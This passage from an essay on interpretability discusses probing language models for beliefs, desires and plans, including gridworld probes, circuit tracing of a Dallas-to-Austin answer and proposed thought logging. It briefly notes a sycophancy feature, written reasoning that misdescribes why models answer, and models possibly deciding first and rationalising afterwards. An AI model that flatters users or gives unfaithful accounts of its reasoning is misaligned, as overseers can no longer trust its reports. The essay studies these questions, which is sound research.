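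To find out how the model represented the grid, they trained a small neural network on activations from a middle layer, taken just before the model began to reason. The network predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11×11 grids it was right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe. The resulting map was blurred, particularly for walls, but the most likely positions it showed for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

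The researchers then worked out which moves would be best if the decoded map were the real grid. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

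But about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid, which predicted them better than the decoded map did. The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of how many moves were optimal on only one of the two.

| Grid size | Optimal only on the true grid, per 1,000 moves | Optimal only on the decoded map, per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 86 | 13 |
| 15×15 | 131 | 128 |

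If the model had been acting on the decoded map, the second number should have been larger. Most likely, the model had no need for an imprecise copy of the grid because it could still read the original text, which stayed in its context window while it reasoned.

The 57.9 per cent figure is also less impressive than it sounds. On an open grid with the goal above and to the right, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a map that puts the goal in slightly the wrong place will make some mistakes look sensible by luck. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test the same mistakes on equally inaccurate maps, such as ones that move the goal a square or two in a random direction, but they report no such comparison.

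They report that the decoded map does better than the true grid when they consider the three, five or ten most likely positions for the agent and the goal, instead of one. But considering more positions makes it easier for any move to count as optimal, and they did not consider extra positions for the true grid.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first five right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe was more accurate on the next move (66 per cent, up from 42) but less accurate on sequences of five or more. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then focus on the next step.

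The last experiment tested whether the model uses the information in its activations. It used *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The runs were on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best on both. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once did change it when this was done at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. When the same move was best on both grids, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure was not just disrupting the model.

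We can't learn much about the map from either outcome. Replacing the activations for the grid at every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing the activations just before the answer is close to replacing the decision itself. The model may still use the map even though the interventions at single layers failed, because it could have recovered the true positions from layers that the researchers didn't change.

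The experiments also don't identify the model's *desire*. A map that marks the goal square shows where the square is, but not whether the model wants to reach it. Researchers could look for the desire by giving the model the same grids and instructing it to stay as far from the goal square as possible. If the map stayed the same while the moves reversed, something else in the network must have changed, and that would be a candidate for the desire.

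### "Texas" and "say a capital"

There is better evidence of two internal states acting jointly in a much simpler task. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model first worked out internally that Dallas is in Texas, then combined features for "Texas" and "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This swap would have made no difference if the model had only memorised that "Austin" follows "Dallas" and "capital".

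With a different prompt, the researchers changed the operation but not the word it applied to. The model normally completes "the opposite of small is" with "large". When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", it produced "little".

A stronger test would make both kinds of change to one prompt. If the model also had features for "say the largest city", we would expect these answers:

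| | "Say a capital" | "Say the largest city" |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | Austin | Houston |
| "California" | Sacramento | Los Angeles |

A single state that meant "answer Austin" could produce only one of the four.

The "Texas" feature functions rather like a belief about where Dallas is. It is less clear whether the "say a capital" feature is like a desire. It disposes the model to produce a certain kind of word, with other information determining which one. It also has a desire's direction of fit, since if the model answers "Texas", the answer is at fault, not the feature.

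But "say a capital" specifies an action, whereas a desire is for an outcome and can lead to many actions. Someone who wants a friend to know the capital of Texas could write it down or point to it on a map. If they had promised not to name it, they could describe it as the city where the state legislature meets. The experiment gives no reason to think that "say a capital" would lead the model to do any of this.

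Some features in a language model's activations may be like intentions. Iwan Williams compared such features with a standard list of the marks of intention, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reviews the results. The features can direct what a model produces, concern words at least ten tokens ahead, and be abstract enough for several outputs to satisfy them. Williams doubts that they involve the same kind of commitment as human intentions. For example, when Claude has settled on a word to end a rhyming couplet, another word it considered can still affect how it writes the line. Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, who wrote the review, reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind and let it influence how they carry out their main plan.

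For the travel agent, the nearest equivalent would be the decision to call a booking tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses probes to look for such decisions in reasoning models, then suppresses or injects the signal and examines how the models' later reasoning changes. It considers the possibility that a model decides first and then writes reasons to justify the decision. If so, any beliefs and desires that led to the decision must have had their effect before the model wrote its reasons.

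### Chalmers's thought log

A researcher who wanted to know everything an agent believed and wanted would need far more than a few probes. For the thought logging that Chalmers proposes, a second system would keep a running list of the agent's attitudes, based on its computation and perhaps its surroundings. Part of a log for the travel agent might look like this:

- Goal: the user is at the meeting on Thursday.
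- Belief (credence 0.2): the train will be on time.
- Belief (credence 0.95): the flight will be on time.
- Goal: I book the flight.
- Action: I book the flight.

A log like this would not establish that the agent has a belief-desire complex, because it doesn't record which attitudes led to which. Chalmers suggests linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, which he calls *reason logging*. Every link would be a causal claim, so researchers would need interventions to check it.

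Chalmers himself describes many obstacles. One of the less serious is that an agent may have endlessly many implicit beliefs, like the ones about the number of planets. This is manageable if the log covers only active attitudes, or only the most important ones.

*Researchers don't know in advance what to look for.* A probe for whether the agent believes the trains are running will not reveal that it believes its user hates flying. Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody anticipated, but these mostly represent concepts, not whole propositions. They are also easy to misread. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is sycophantic, but that doesn't show that the model aims to flatter, since people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or having it as a goal.

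*Training a probe requires examples with known answers.* Researchers know the true state of an Othello board, but they rarely know all the facts about a working agent's situation, and they know even less about its goals. They might address this by training probes on copies of a model that they have deliberately given different goals, such as pleasing graders or pleasing users. A probe trained this way could still miss goals that arise in ordinary training, if the network represents those differently.

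*A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of its beliefs and desires.* It is the closest thing to a ready-made record of them, since it consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But it often misdescribes why the model gave its answer, and it is likely to omit important beliefs or desires.

*What a belief is about may depend on the believer's surroundings.* Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers and taps seems exactly like water but is a different substance. When people there say "water", they mean that substance, even if everything relevant inside their heads is the same as in ours. Similarly, two AI travel agents with identical activations could have beliefs about two different trains. Chalmers would either give the logging system information about the surroundings or have it log only what doesn't depend on them, such as a belief about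 "the clear liquid around here".

Philosophers also have no complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, so they could not always say whether an entry in the log was correct. Chalmers expects the project to take decades but thinks partial progress is possible sooner.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers could even justify writing "belief" at the start of an entry, because the state might instead be an *acceptance*. This is the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a woman with a flight to catch may plan as though her train will be late, without believing that it will be. If she were only meeting a friend, she would plan as though it will be on time. Her belief about the train is the same in both cases because it depends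 on her evidence, while what she accepts changes with what is at stake.

Standard probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. States of acceptance also guide action, occur across many subjects and have to fit together to some degree, so they could do well on most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe a system in many different situations, changing the evidence in some and the stakes in others. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody could work out that birds fly by studying a feather in isolation. They favour *severe tests*, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

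Some results on truth probes support this objection. Ying and colleagues paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The instruction is not evidence about anything the statements describe, so it should not have changed what the model believed. On their scale, a probe that still followed the literal truth would score 0, and one that followed what the instruction called for would score 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored close to 0.5, so an instruction to pretend was enough to change whatever they were reading.

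Role play raises the same problem. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny all knowledge of DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ask whether a persona changes a model's internal representations of truth or only what it writes. If the model still internally represented DNA as real while denying knowledge of it, the denial would look like part of the performance. If that representation changed too, researchers would have to find out whether it changed back when the role play ended.

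Observing varied behaviour is not enough either, because agents with fixed beliefs also act differently when the stakes change. Suppose again that the flight costs 60 more than the train, and that the agent has a credence of 0.7 that the train will be on time. If the meeting is worth 100, relying on the train has an expected loss of 30, so the agent takes the train. If the meeting is worth 300, the expected loss is 90, so it takes the flight. Another agent would make the same bookings if it accepted that the train would be late only when planning for the more important meeting.

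A probe could help tell these two agents apart. The first agent's reading for the train's reliability should be the same for both meetings. In the second agent, either that reading should fall when the meeting is important, or the researchers should find another state that changes with the stakes. So Friedman and Duede's objection applies to probes trained on one list of sentences in one context, but not to readings taken while varying the evidence and the stakes. They also want to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour, although they think behaviour should come first.

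### Testing for a complex from the inside

Researchers could use these methods together to test whether the travel agent has a belief-desire complex. As before, *p* is its credence that the train will be on time and *V* is the value it places on getting the user to her meeting on time.

1. Train one probe to read *p* and another to read *V*. Use many different wordings, including negations such as "the strike will not go ahead", and keep some combinations of *p* and *V* for testing.
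2. Check what each reading follows. News about the trains should change the reading of *p* but not of *V*, and news about the meeting should do the reverse. If the reading of *p* falls whenever the meeting becomes more important, the probe may have found an acceptance.
3. Change each state directly, without changing the text. Use the probes to confirm that the other state has stayed the same, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.
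4. Change both states in every combination, as in the factorial design for trained-in beliefs and goals, and compare the agent's bookings with the predictions.
5. Add a strike alert to the text while holding the internal state for *p* at its earlier value. If the agent still switches to the flight, the alert must be affecting it by some other route.
6. Check whether changing *p* also affects other decisions, such as whether to tell a visitor to wait at the station.

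The fourth step gives the most specific predictions, particularly if the researchers also vary the fare. The agent should book the flight when *V*(1 − *p*) is more than the extra cost.

| *p* | *V* | *V*(1 − *p*) | Flight costs 60 more | Flight costs 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 | Train | Train |
| 0.2 | 50 | 40 | Train | Flight |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | Train | Train |
| 0.2 | 100 | 80 | Flight | Flight |

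If we start from the top row and the flight costs 60 more, changing both states should make the agent book it, but changing either one alone should not. If the flight costs only 30 more, changing *p* alone should be enough. If some internal change makes the agent book the flight in all eight cases, the researchers have probably found the decision itself, or a proxy state that directly causes it.

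If changing the state for *p* at one layer had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret than a success. The agent might not use that state, or it might have recovered the original value from elsewhere, as GPT-OSS-20B could have done with the grid. The researchers could change *p* at several layers at once, but they would have to alter only the part of the activations that represents *p*, because replacing all the activations would in effect give the agent a different alert to read.

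Even if every prediction came true, the state for *V* might not be a desire. It could be a belief about how much the meeting matters *to the user*, which affects the booking only because the agent also wants to help her. To test this, researchers could run the same model in a simulation where its task is to make her miss the important meetings. If the reading of *V* stayed high while the bookings reversed, *V* would be a belief, and the researchers would still have to find the desire.
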